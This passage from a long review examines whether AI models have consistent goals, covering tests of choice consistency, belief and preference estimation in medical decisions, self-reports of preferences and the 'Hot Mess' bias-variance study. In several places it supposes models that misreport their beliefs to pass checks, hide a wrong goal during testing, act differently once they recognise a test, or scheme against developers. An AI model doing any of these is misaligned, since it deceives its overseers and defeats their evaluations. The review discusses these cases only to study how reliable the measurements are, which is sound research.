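The figures are also hard to believe. Wen counts 88 GARP violations for the biotechnology expert. If they occurred across the 100 runs, at least 12 runs had none and scored 1, which alone brings the mean to 0.12. For the mean to be 0.127, the other 88 runs would have to average less than 0.01, which is possible only if some price changed more than a hundredfold between rounds. The row for GPT, which Wen credits to the 2023 study, lists three violations and a mean score of 0.873, but if 97 runs had no violations, the mean can't be below 0.97. The 2023 study itself reports means of at least 0.997 for the standard tasks.

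An error in recording or scoring the choices therefore seems more likely than a sharp drop in consistency. Until someone repeats the experiment, the null result for assigned characters is better evidence, although it comes from different models and milder roles.

No published GARP test appears to use budget tasks on a model released in 2026. The evidence on current models comes from other kinds of choices.

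### Trade-offs between moral answers

Seror adapted the budget task to moral questions. He asked 39 models five questions about how acceptable it is, on a scale from 0 to 5, to do things such as withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings or use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. In each of 161 rounds, the model had to choose one of 100 combinations of answers. The combinations satisfied a constraint that worked like a budget, so raising one answer might require lowering or raising another.

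Seror had language models choose from lists of ready-made combinations because they often made arithmetic errors when they had to satisfy the constraint themselves. A model's favourite combination might be missing from a list, so he compared each model with simulated random choosers facing the same lists instead of requiring it to pass GARP exactly.

None of the 39 models fully satisfied GARP. Seven were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, and two of those were more consistent than 99%. If all 39 had chosen at random, we would expect about two to reach the 95% mark by luck. Some models therefore had a real pattern in their answers, but one or two of the seven may have been lucky, and the other 32 did not clearly differ from random choosers. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 (1B), a very small model, so passing this test does not require much ability.

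The seven models' fitted ideal answers were close to neutral, between 2.2 and 3.06. An agent that always picked the combination nearest the middle of the scale would also be consistent, so the pattern could reflect a habit of giving moderate answers. Seror's comparison with direct questions does bear on goals. When he asked the five questions without a constraint, the models tended to express less support for using personal data, restricting people's autonomy and leaving moral decisions to machines than their constrained choices implied. However, he warns that the fitted preferences have limited validity because the models' choices violate GARP.

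### Choosing between pairs

A simpler test offers a model two options at a time and checks whether its preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on pairs of gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The study collected 60,000 choices, using six ways of writing the odds and prizes.

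Because the answers varied, Song and colleagues tested two statistical forms of transitivity. The weaker form requires the majority choices across repeated comparisons to form a single ranking. The other allows the model to draw a new ranking each time, as long as every ranking is transitive. Of 600 tests, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt used percentages and dollar signs, so the format mattered here as well.

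This is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble exactly half the time. That would satisfy both forms of transitivity, as would choosing at random. The changing-rankings form consistently fitted the versions without chat training best, as we would expect if their choices were close to even. These versions may have satisfied transitivity because they lacked preferences.

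*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applied similar tests to five newer models, using scenarios that set moral principles against each other. Varying the scenarios' severity and order of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only eight sets passed when the model also had to pick the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time, a standard that random choices would fail. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and six meeting the stricter standard. No model's choices fitted a ranking in all 12 sets, so whether a model appears to have a stable moral ranking depends on the severity of the case and the order of presentation.

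### Do more capable models have more coherent values?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted utility functions to models' choices between many different outcomes and reported that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. If this is right, we could learn a capable model's goals from its choices, including goals its developers never intended.

Ajayi and colleagues tested this claim with outcomes from the same study. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from the weakest to the strongest form of whatever made it desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should prefer a better version at least as often. A curve of seven results passed if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved.

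Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the stronger one about 97% of the time, so they could tell which was better. But their choices contradicted each other, because a model might prefer the stronger version to the weaker one, yet choose the weaker one more often when each was paired with the same alternative.

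The share of curves that passed did not rise steadily with size. It often rose when a model had time to reason, but not always:

| Curves that passed | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues caution that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, so comparisons within a model family may not isolate the effect of size.

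Their test also has limits. One reversed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail, although the closest steadily rising curve usually fitted the results well. A model that ignored the differences between versions would get a perfect score, because its curves would be flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and also notably flat curves. With reasoning, only 58% of its results showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Flat curves may be reasonable if an outcome is much better or worse than the alternative in all seven versions, but because they pass the test, a high pass rate is not always a sign of finely ordered values.

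The models were least consistent on religion and personal freedom and most consistent on preserving life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that this rules out ordinary noise, which should affect all topics equally. But in the logit model, noise reverses a choice more often when two options are close in utility. A model with a fixed goal could therefore contradict itself more often on contested topics because it assigns the options there closer utilities.

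The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Ajayi and colleagues' data, the version of an outcome helped to predict held-out choices, so the models' preferences were real, but they were less orderly than a good fit to a fixed set of choices might imply.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models against four axioms that together imply that an agent maximises expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, must rank them transitively, and must not change its ranking abruptly when the odds change slightly. The fourth axiom, independence, requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. According to Andrews's summary, violations were widespread, but models that used more tokens to reason complied substantially better.

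If a contradiction disappears when a model has more time to reason, a mistake is the more natural explanation, because extra time should improve the model's calculations without changing its goals. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. GLM-4.5 became less coherent with it.

### How much would the traveller pay?

AI agents increasingly choose on behalf of people who describe their preferences in words. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models turn such descriptions into consistent dollar values. They asked the models how much the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

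Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $300, and up to $500 for one listed at $350. The first flight is worth $100 more than its price and the second $150 more, so the two offers would be equally good if the second flight cost $50 more. If the model answers "$90" when asked directly for this price increase, no single value for each flight fits all its answers.

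Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked every question 15 times. They divided the questions into nine groups, each with its own description of a person, and tested whether a model's answers within each group fit a consistent set of values. They could reject this hypothesis in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 (27B).

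Even the best-fitting values left typical errors of 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest errors for flights and hotels but the fewest rejections, probably because its answers varied more. More variation makes inconsistency harder to establish, so a noisier model can look more consistent in a statistical test.

The kind of question could also change which offer a model would pick. The two kinds clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, and GPT-5.5 was among the models with the fewest.

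Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a model serves someone else's objective. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers, so random variation between runs can't explain the disagreements. If the traveller's preferences can be expressed as dollar values, the model's answers to at least one kind of question must be wrong about some of them. But the study had no data from real travellers, so it can't show which answers were wrong, or whether a model with consistent answers would have valued the flights correctly.

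### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflicts arise because some tests are stricter than others. A model that picks the better of two options 60% of the time satisfies the weaker form of transitivity, because the better option wins most comparisons. But it will soon contradict itself if we ask for one choice from each of many pairs. Ford and colleagues' test is stricter still, since it can detect a steady difference of a few dollars between two averages. The same model could pass Song and colleagues' test and fail this one.

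The answer format also affects scores. GPT-3.5's scores on risky assets fell from near perfect to a mean of 0.843 when it had to choose from a list instead of naming its own bundle. A model that names its own bundle can stay consistent by following a formula, such as a fixed split of the budget. When it chooses from a list, it has to compare options that may all look plausible, and their order can influence it. It is therefore hard to tell which model is more consistent by comparing studies that used different formats.

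The budget studies had only two goods and 25 rounds, while Seror's study had five questions and 161 rounds. More rounds create more opportunities for contradictions, and simple rules are harder to apply when the trade-offs involve several answers at once. Andrews suggests using richer tasks for this reason. But extra goods can reduce a test's power, so the tester would need to check the power again.

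Newer models seem to handle some formats better. But the newest models in these studies still had inconsistent dollar values, and GPT-5.4 was less coherent than its smaller version. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of the task, someone would need to run the same tests on successive generations.

### Training models to be consistent

Developers could also use these tests to change a model's choices. Andrews proposes adding a penalty of 1 − CCEI to a model's training, but does not report a training run. A program would generate budget tasks, collect the model's choices, calculate their CCEI and adjust the model to reduce the penalty alongside its other training targets, without anyone supplying correct answers. Small changes in the choices produce small changes in the penalty, which makes it easier to train on than an index that jumps. Andrews also recommends describing each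 problem in several ways, so that the penalty covers contradictions between paraphrases.

The penalty doesn't favour the intended objective over any other. In our example, Record 2 has a penalty of 0.25. The agent could reduce it to zero by buying (6, 3) and (3, 6), as the investor wants. It could also reach zero by putting all its money into asset B every time, which would leave the investor with nothing half the time. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as an addition to other training rather than a replacement for it.

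Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that such a penalty might disrupt training in unexpected ways and that someone would have to choose its weight. They also doubt that the CCEI is reliable enough to serve as a target, citing the low agreement that Nitsch and colleagues found between people's repeated scores. They propose training a model on examples of consistent behaviour instead.

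They simulated 50,000 consumers who each made 50 choices among three goods. For each choice, a program drew random bundles until it found one that did not violate GARP together with the consumer's earlier choices. They used these records to train Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They then gave it the first 35 choices of each of the 154 people in Ahn and colleagues' three-asset experiment and had it predict the rest.

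Training reduced Chronos-2's average error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5 to 15 choices. When predicting ten choices ahead, the trained model did better for 121 of the 154 people, although only 20 of them satisfied GARP. The baseline was Chronos-2 before this training, so some of the gain may have come from training on many examples of how people divide a fixed budget. A comparison with a model trained on inconsistent choices from the same budgets would show how much consistency contributed.

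Aguiar and Kashaev measured how well a model predicts other people's choices. They did not test whether the model's own forecasts satisfy GARP, and accurate forecasts of an inconsistent person's choices should sometimes violate it. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that training an AI agent on consistent data gives it a more stable goal.

If developers train an agent to score well, a high score becomes weaker evidence that it has a stable goal outside the test. With ten rounds at each of our two sets of prices, a random chooser scores at least 0.95 only about 6% of the time. If we initially thought an agent was equally likely to be a maximiser or a random chooser, a score that high would raise our confidence that it is a maximiser to about 94%. But suppose training has taught 80% of agents without a stable goal to score at least 0.95 on these tasks, for instance by always splitting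 the budget in half. The same score would then raise our confidence to only about 56%.

A tester can recover some of the lost evidence by keeping certain test formats, such as restated prices or tasks with new odds, out of training. Even then, a model that recognises a test may choose differently than it would in ordinary use.

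## Can a model's beliefs and preferences be estimated separately?

A false belief and a different goal can produce the same choices, but if we knew the belief, we could work out the goal. Yamin and colleagues tried this with language models that diagnose patients. They asked each model how likely a patient was to be ill, asked separately what it would decide, and estimated the preferences that best explained its decisions given those probabilities.

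### From a probability to a decision

In their study, a model can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Three numbers describe its preferences: the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose a doctor thinks a missed illness is five times as bad as a false alarm and a deferral is half as bad. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost:

| Decision | Expected cost if illness has a 20% chance | Expected cost if illness has a 60% chance |
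|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Rule out | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Defer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With these penalties, the doctor should rule the illness out when its probability is below 10%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. So the doctor should defer at 20% and diagnose at 60%. If deferring were impossible, the doctor should diagnose above 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.

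We can also work backwards from a model's choices to its preferences. Suppose it switches from deferring to diagnosing at a 50% probability of illness. By the model's preferences, deferring must then be half as bad as a false alarm. If it switches from ruling out to deferring at 10%, deferring must also be a tenth as bad as a missed illness. A missed illness is therefore five times as bad as a false alarm by the model's preferences.

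Real models don't switch so cleanly, so Yamin and colleagues used the logit model and chose the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because multiplying every cost by ten and making the decisions ten times as noisy would predict the same behaviour.

### How much of the loss comes from each?

Once we have estimated a model's belief and the weight it gives each kind of error, we can calculate how much better it would do if we corrected only one of them. Suppose the patient above has a 60% chance of being ill. The model's estimate is 20%, and it gives a missed illness no more weight than a false alarm. It therefore rules the illness out, which has an expected loss of 3 by the doctor's standards.

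| What we correct | Decision | Expected cost to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rule out | 3 |
| Only the costs | Defer | 0.5 |
| Only the belief | Diagnose | 0.4 |
| Both | Diagnose | 0.4 |

Correcting the costs reduces the loss by 2.5 and correcting the belief reduces it by 2.6, but correcting both also reduces it by only 2.6. Because the two reductions overlap, we can say how much each correction would help by itself, but not how much of the loss came from the belief and how much from the costs.

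Yamin and colleagues made the same comparison over whole sets of patients, using each patient's true condition instead of expected costs. They then tested the predictions by giving the models either the intended costs or the correct probabilities and measuring how much the loss actually fell.

### Four models and four illnesses

The patients came from two real datasets, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and from two probability models that a clinician had specified, one for fever in children and one for colic in crying infants. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings. They asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to match the other.

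This table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given its reported belief and a particular set of costs. For the last two columns, the prompt also gave a probability of illness, and the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions.

| | Costs the model stated in general | Costs it stated for each patient | Fitted costs | Fitted, given its own estimate | Fitted, given the true probability |
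|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% | 91% |

Showing the models the patient's details didn't reliably make their stated costs more accurate. But the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the model used. People can sincerely believe that a missed illness should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still not act that way. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the models don't act on their ideals, rather than because they don't know how they act.

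The fitted costs have problems too. On infant crying, the costs that Llama stated in general matched 66% of its decisions, while the fitted ones matched only 60%. This can happen because the logit method finds the costs that make the whole set of decisions most likely, and those may not match the most decisions. The percentages for fitted costs are therefore not the highest that fixed costs could reach.

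### Telling the model the costs

When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. They moved in the wrong direction in some settings, including 12.5% of GPT-5's settings at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) likewise found that capable models changed their emergency triage recommendations when told different costs.

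The predicted improvement from correcting only the costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement, so the method gave a useful but rough idea of where the instruction would help. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the calculation used the costs the model seemed to have adopted instead of the instructed costs. This suggests that the first prediction missed mainly because the models followed the instruction imperfectly.

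A tester couldn't have calculated the second figure in advance, though. The researchers had to fit the adopted costs to the decisions made after the instruction, and those decisions also determined the actual improvement. The 0.91 does show that a change in costs is a good summary of what happened.

### Telling the model the probabilities

Giving the models the true probability of illness did not help most where the method attributed the largest losses to wrong beliefs. That pattern should have appeared if the information corrected the models' beliefs without changing their preferences. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 only when the fitted costs were also allowed to change.

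This is a serious problem for anyone who diagnoses a failure by supplying information, as we did when we told the agent in Record 1 the odds. In this study, the information also changed the models' apparent preferences. They acted as if deferring had become worse compared with making an error. A tester who saw the decisions change could wrongly conclude that a false belief had caused the earlier decisions.

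The fitted costs also shifted when the prompt contained an estimate the model itself had made in another conversation, so new information about the patient can't be the whole explanation. Simply having a number in the prompt seems to have made the models more decisive.

The way the study measured deferral may explain part of this. The prompt asked whether the models could make a decision, and the researchers counted "No" as a deferral instead of having the models choose from a list of three actions. A model may reasonably say that it can't decide from a short description but can decide once it has a probability, even if it doesn't dislike deferring any more than before. The method would record this as a change in preferences. Researchers could check whether the effect remains when deferral is an explicit option and the prompt explains what would happen next.

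### Weak points in the estimates

Under the ordinary prompt, some models deferred almost every time in some settings. From such a record we can infer that the model assigns a low cost to deferring, but almost nothing about how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, because any ratio between those two costs fits if the cost of deferring is low enough. The fitted costs will also match nearly every decision, just as almost any record passes GARP when the budgets leave little room for violations. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning had a match rate of 98.6% on diabetes, while its stated costs matched none of its decisions. We would expect this if the model gave nearly the same answer to every question. To judge the fitted costs, we should compare their match rate with that of a rule that always predicts the model's most common decision.

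A good fit also doesn't prove that the model is weighing costs. The model might diagnose heart disease whenever the record mentions a particular abnormality. If it also reports a higher probability in those cases, costs and beliefs will predict its decisions well even though it never combines them. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

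They also had to assume a form for the preferences. Their formula treats a missed illness as equally bad for every patient. A model that treated a missed heart condition as worse in a young patient than in an old one would seem inconsistent, even if it did so every time. As with the formula for risk in the investment studies, a consistent preference that this formula leaves out will look like noise.

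The method depends most heavily on the reported probabilities, and the researchers checked these in several ways:

- They added random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average. The typical cost ratio under the ordinary prompt changed by at most 2.5%.
- They averaged five reports for each patient instead of using one, which changed the typical ratio by less than 2%.
- They asked for the probability again in a prompt that also listed the costs. The estimated costs were similar for most models, but differed more for Llama.

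The first two checks show that random errors in the reports matter little, but these checks don't cover a model that always reports a different belief from the one it acts on. Suppose a model can't defer and treats a missed illness as five times as bad as a false alarm, so it starts diagnosing when it thinks the chance of illness is one in six. If it always reports half of what it believes, it will report a chance of one in twelve when it starts diagnosing, and we will wrongly conclude that it treats a missed illness as 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

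### Do reported beliefs guide decisions?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reported beliefs of the same four models on the same illnesses. It derived two conditions that should hold if an agent acts on the probability it reports, whatever the agent's preferences.

The first is that the report should contain all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model reports a 30% chance of illness for a group of patients. If the ones it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions reflect information missing from its reports.

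The second condition is that the model's decisions should change with its beliefs. As it reports a higher probability that the patient is ill, it should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

The researchers prove that the data could have come from an agent that holds the reported beliefs and approximately maximises some utility function if and only if both conditions hold. The proof assumes that utility depends only on the action and the patient's true condition. Without this restriction, we could explain any behaviour by giving the agent a separate preference for each patient.

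All 16 combinations of model and illness failed the first condition, though mostly by modest margins. Adding the model's decision to its reported probability reduced the average error in predicting the illness by about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. The second condition had only one clear violation, by Llama on fever.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests. The model that always reports half of what it believes would pass, because its report leaves out no information (doubling it gives the real belief) and its decisions still move in the right direction. But we would badly misjudge its costs if we took its reports at face value.

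The method may suit more capable models better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The questions asked for probabilities, ordinary decisions, bets, and decisions with stated costs. They then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single number, which they interpreted as the model's belief.

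This worked well for the best models, for which a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from the other answers. Of three models examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra also came closest to switching decisions at the instructed probability. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

Even a model that has beliefs in this sense may not have the same belief in every conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If a tester asks for the belief in one conversation and the decision in another, the model may reach a different belief in each. Averaging many reports gives the model's typical belief,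 but not the one behind a particular decision.

A model's beliefs can also change with the stakes. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) asked six small models for a probability based on the evidence alone, then asked again alongside a decision with stated costs. When the models answered without reasoning, the probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what sampling noise would explain. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability in the same answer. If we assume that the stakes don't affect a model's beliefs when they do, we will attribute the resulting change in its decisions to its preferences.

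Both problems shrank when the researchers trained the models to keep their original estimates and choose the action those estimates implied. The models did this less reliably when the costs were presented in unfamiliar ways.

### Fixing the costs in advance

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided estimating preferences at all. They told the model the costs and gave it a table of past cases from which it could work out the correct probability. They then divided the loss into two parts:

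- *Belief loss* is the extra cost of doing what the reported belief implies instead of what the true probability implies.
- The *optimisation residual* is the extra cost of what the model actually did, compared with what its reported belief implies.

Our patient has a 60% chance of illness, but the model reports a belief of 20%, which implies deferring under the doctor's costs. The belief loss is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the residual is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. These add up to the whole loss of 2.6, but only because the method corrects the use of the costs before the belief. If we corrected the belief first, that alone would lead the model to the right diagnosis, and we would attribute the whole loss to the belief.

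When they could reason, several recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no errors on the simplest problems. With more complicated tables, their losses came mainly from inaccurate beliefs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large residuals even on simple problems.

A residual could mean that the model miscalculated, ignored the stated costs or acted on a belief other than the one it reported. To narrow this down, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 both the probability and the costs, so it only had to choose an action. It reliably chose the best action with reasoning, but did so only 87% to 90% of the time without it. Since the costs were the same in both cases, the difference looks more like the result of miscalculation than of a different goal.

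Their training experiments give another reason for caution about reported beliefs. When they rewarded the small model Qwen3-8B only for good decisions, its decisions improved much more than its reported probabilities did. A model can therefore learn to decide well without being able to report accurate beliefs. In that case, its reported beliefs are a poor explanation of its decisions.

### Stated and revealed preferences

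If models could describe their own preferences accurately, we wouldn't need to infer them. Several studies have compared what models say they value with what they choose, and the size of the gap depends on how the researchers ask.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them specific choices. It found that small changes to a prompt often reversed a choice. Some of these reversals were not real inconsistencies. For example, one general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of the specific choices involved sacrificing two. An agent can accept the first sacrifice and reject the second without contradicting itself.

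*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that the models in that study faced no consequences. In its own tests, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. By this standard, the medical decisions are also only statements about what a model would do, since no patient received treatment.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 (405B), the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made few definite choices. The option to defer can cause the same problem in the medical study. Adding a model's own stated ranking to the prompt didn't reliably bring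 its choices closer to that ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), models chose between drugs, policies or software described by four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most to each choice. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. The attribute the model named was the most influential one in the formula only 61% of the time. The other 39% aren't necessarily false reports, because the formula only estimates what drove the choice.

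Researchers need to know a model's true preferences to measure the accuracy of its self-reports directly. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using hidden weights on different attributes. The correlation between the weights the models reported and those that guided their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions without this training could barely guess the weights, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense. Further training on examples of accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate.

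In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that a model can develop a preference long before it can report it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on choices alone. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Models that reported accurately also used more similar internal components for choosing and reporting than models that reported inaccurately. A tester with access to a model's internals might therefore be able to judge whether to trust its report without already knowing its preferences, although the evidence so far comes only from models trained on this one kind of task.

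## Do repeated sampling and ability tests separate the two better?

Random mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, while an agent pursuing a different goal should fail in much the same way each time. Repeated sampling uses this difference to diagnose failures. Ability tests instead measure a skill on its own. An agent that lacks the skill should fail such a test, while an agent with a different goal may pass it. Both methods compare what an agent does with a known right answer, which GARP does not require.

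### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that an AI might fail by being a "hot mess" that pursues no consistent goal, as people often do, rather than by pursuing the wrong goal consistently. He and his co-authors later tried to measure this in a project run by the AI company Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

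error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. A model's *error-incoherence* is its total variance across all questions divided by its total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when all of its error comes from variance.

Suppose two models each get 40% of their answers wrong on questions with two options. The steady model gets the same six questions in ten right on every attempt and the other four wrong. The erratic model gets each question right on 60% of attempts. We can write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and measure error by squared distance, one of several measures in the paper. A wrong answer has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so both models have a mean error of 0.8.

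The steady model always gives the same answer, so all of its error is bias. The erratic model's average answer is (0.6, 0.4), which gives a squared bias of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48 of its error is variance.

| | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 40% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic model | 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

We could fix most of the erratic model's errors by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer, but that would not reduce the steady model's errors.

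The ratio doesn't show how often a model errs. If the erratic model got only 10% of its answers wrong, its error-incoherence would rise to 0.9.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing problems in real software) and a set of safety questions, some about whether a model would want to survive. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed.

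The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more incoherent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. A long attempt may be a sign that the model is already in difficulty, rather than the cause of its incoherent errors. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, errors became slightly less incoherent in every model except Sonnet 4.

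On easy MMLU questions, errors were less incoherent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of question.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. They conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

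### Steady mistakes and shifting goals

Critics questioned whether the ratio can support that conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a writer posting as RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a "propensity". The small models in the bowl experiment had a large bias only because they were bad at the task. He also pointed out that, by this measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly "coherent", while a nearly perfect model is highly "incoherent" if its bias is even smaller than its tiny variance.

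Sohl-Dickstein replied that he and his colleagues had written the accompanying blog post too hastily, and they revised it to make clear that the ratio concerns only the make-up of errors. But he defended the paper, arguing that an AI that schemes against its developers would show up as bias because it would keep producing an outcome they don't want. He was confused by the distinction between ability and propensity, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way.

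That is true, but the distinction is the one between competence failures and goal failures, and the bias term does not capture it. The paper divides bias further into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from the intended one. But a consistent miscalculation and a wrongly learned goal would both fall under the first part.

Our investing agent shows how much the ratio leaves undetermined. At prices (1, 2), the right choice is (6, 3). The table gives the squared distance from that bundle for four agents that we ask many times. The last two each pick between two bundles at random, with equal probability.

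| Agent | Purchases | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a false belief about the odds | (3, 4.5) | 11.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours state B | (3, 4.5) | 11.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the right goal but slips | (4, 4) or (8, 2) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Switches between two wrong goals | (2, 5) or (10, 1) | 0 | 20 | 1 |

An agent that always produces Record 1 has no variance, whatever the cause. If an agent switches between wrong goals, its purchases here happen to average out to the right bundle, so it has no bias.

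The ratio also misses some of the inconsistency that GARP detects. An agent that always produces Record 2 has an error-incoherence of 0 because its answers to each question never vary, although no single goal fits its choices. GARP detects this because it compares answers to different questions.

Still, scattered errors are some evidence that an AI is not a capable agent with one fixed wrong goal. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one defender of the research argued that such an agent would usually have no reason to vary its actions, so it should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did. However, an agent that hides its wrong goal during testing would give the intended answers except for occasional slips, which would look incoherent. Another commenter noted that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in rock-paper-scissors, although this isn't a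 problem for questions with one right answer.

*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes changing the task to find out whether a model failed because it lost track of something it read earlier, didn't look for information it needed, or has the wrong values. The tester would repeat the crucial information just before the decision, then let the model ask for more, and attribute only the remaining failures to its values. The post reports no results. The method has the same weakness as telling our agent the odds, because a reminder may also show the model what the tester wants.

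### Measuring skill apart from effort

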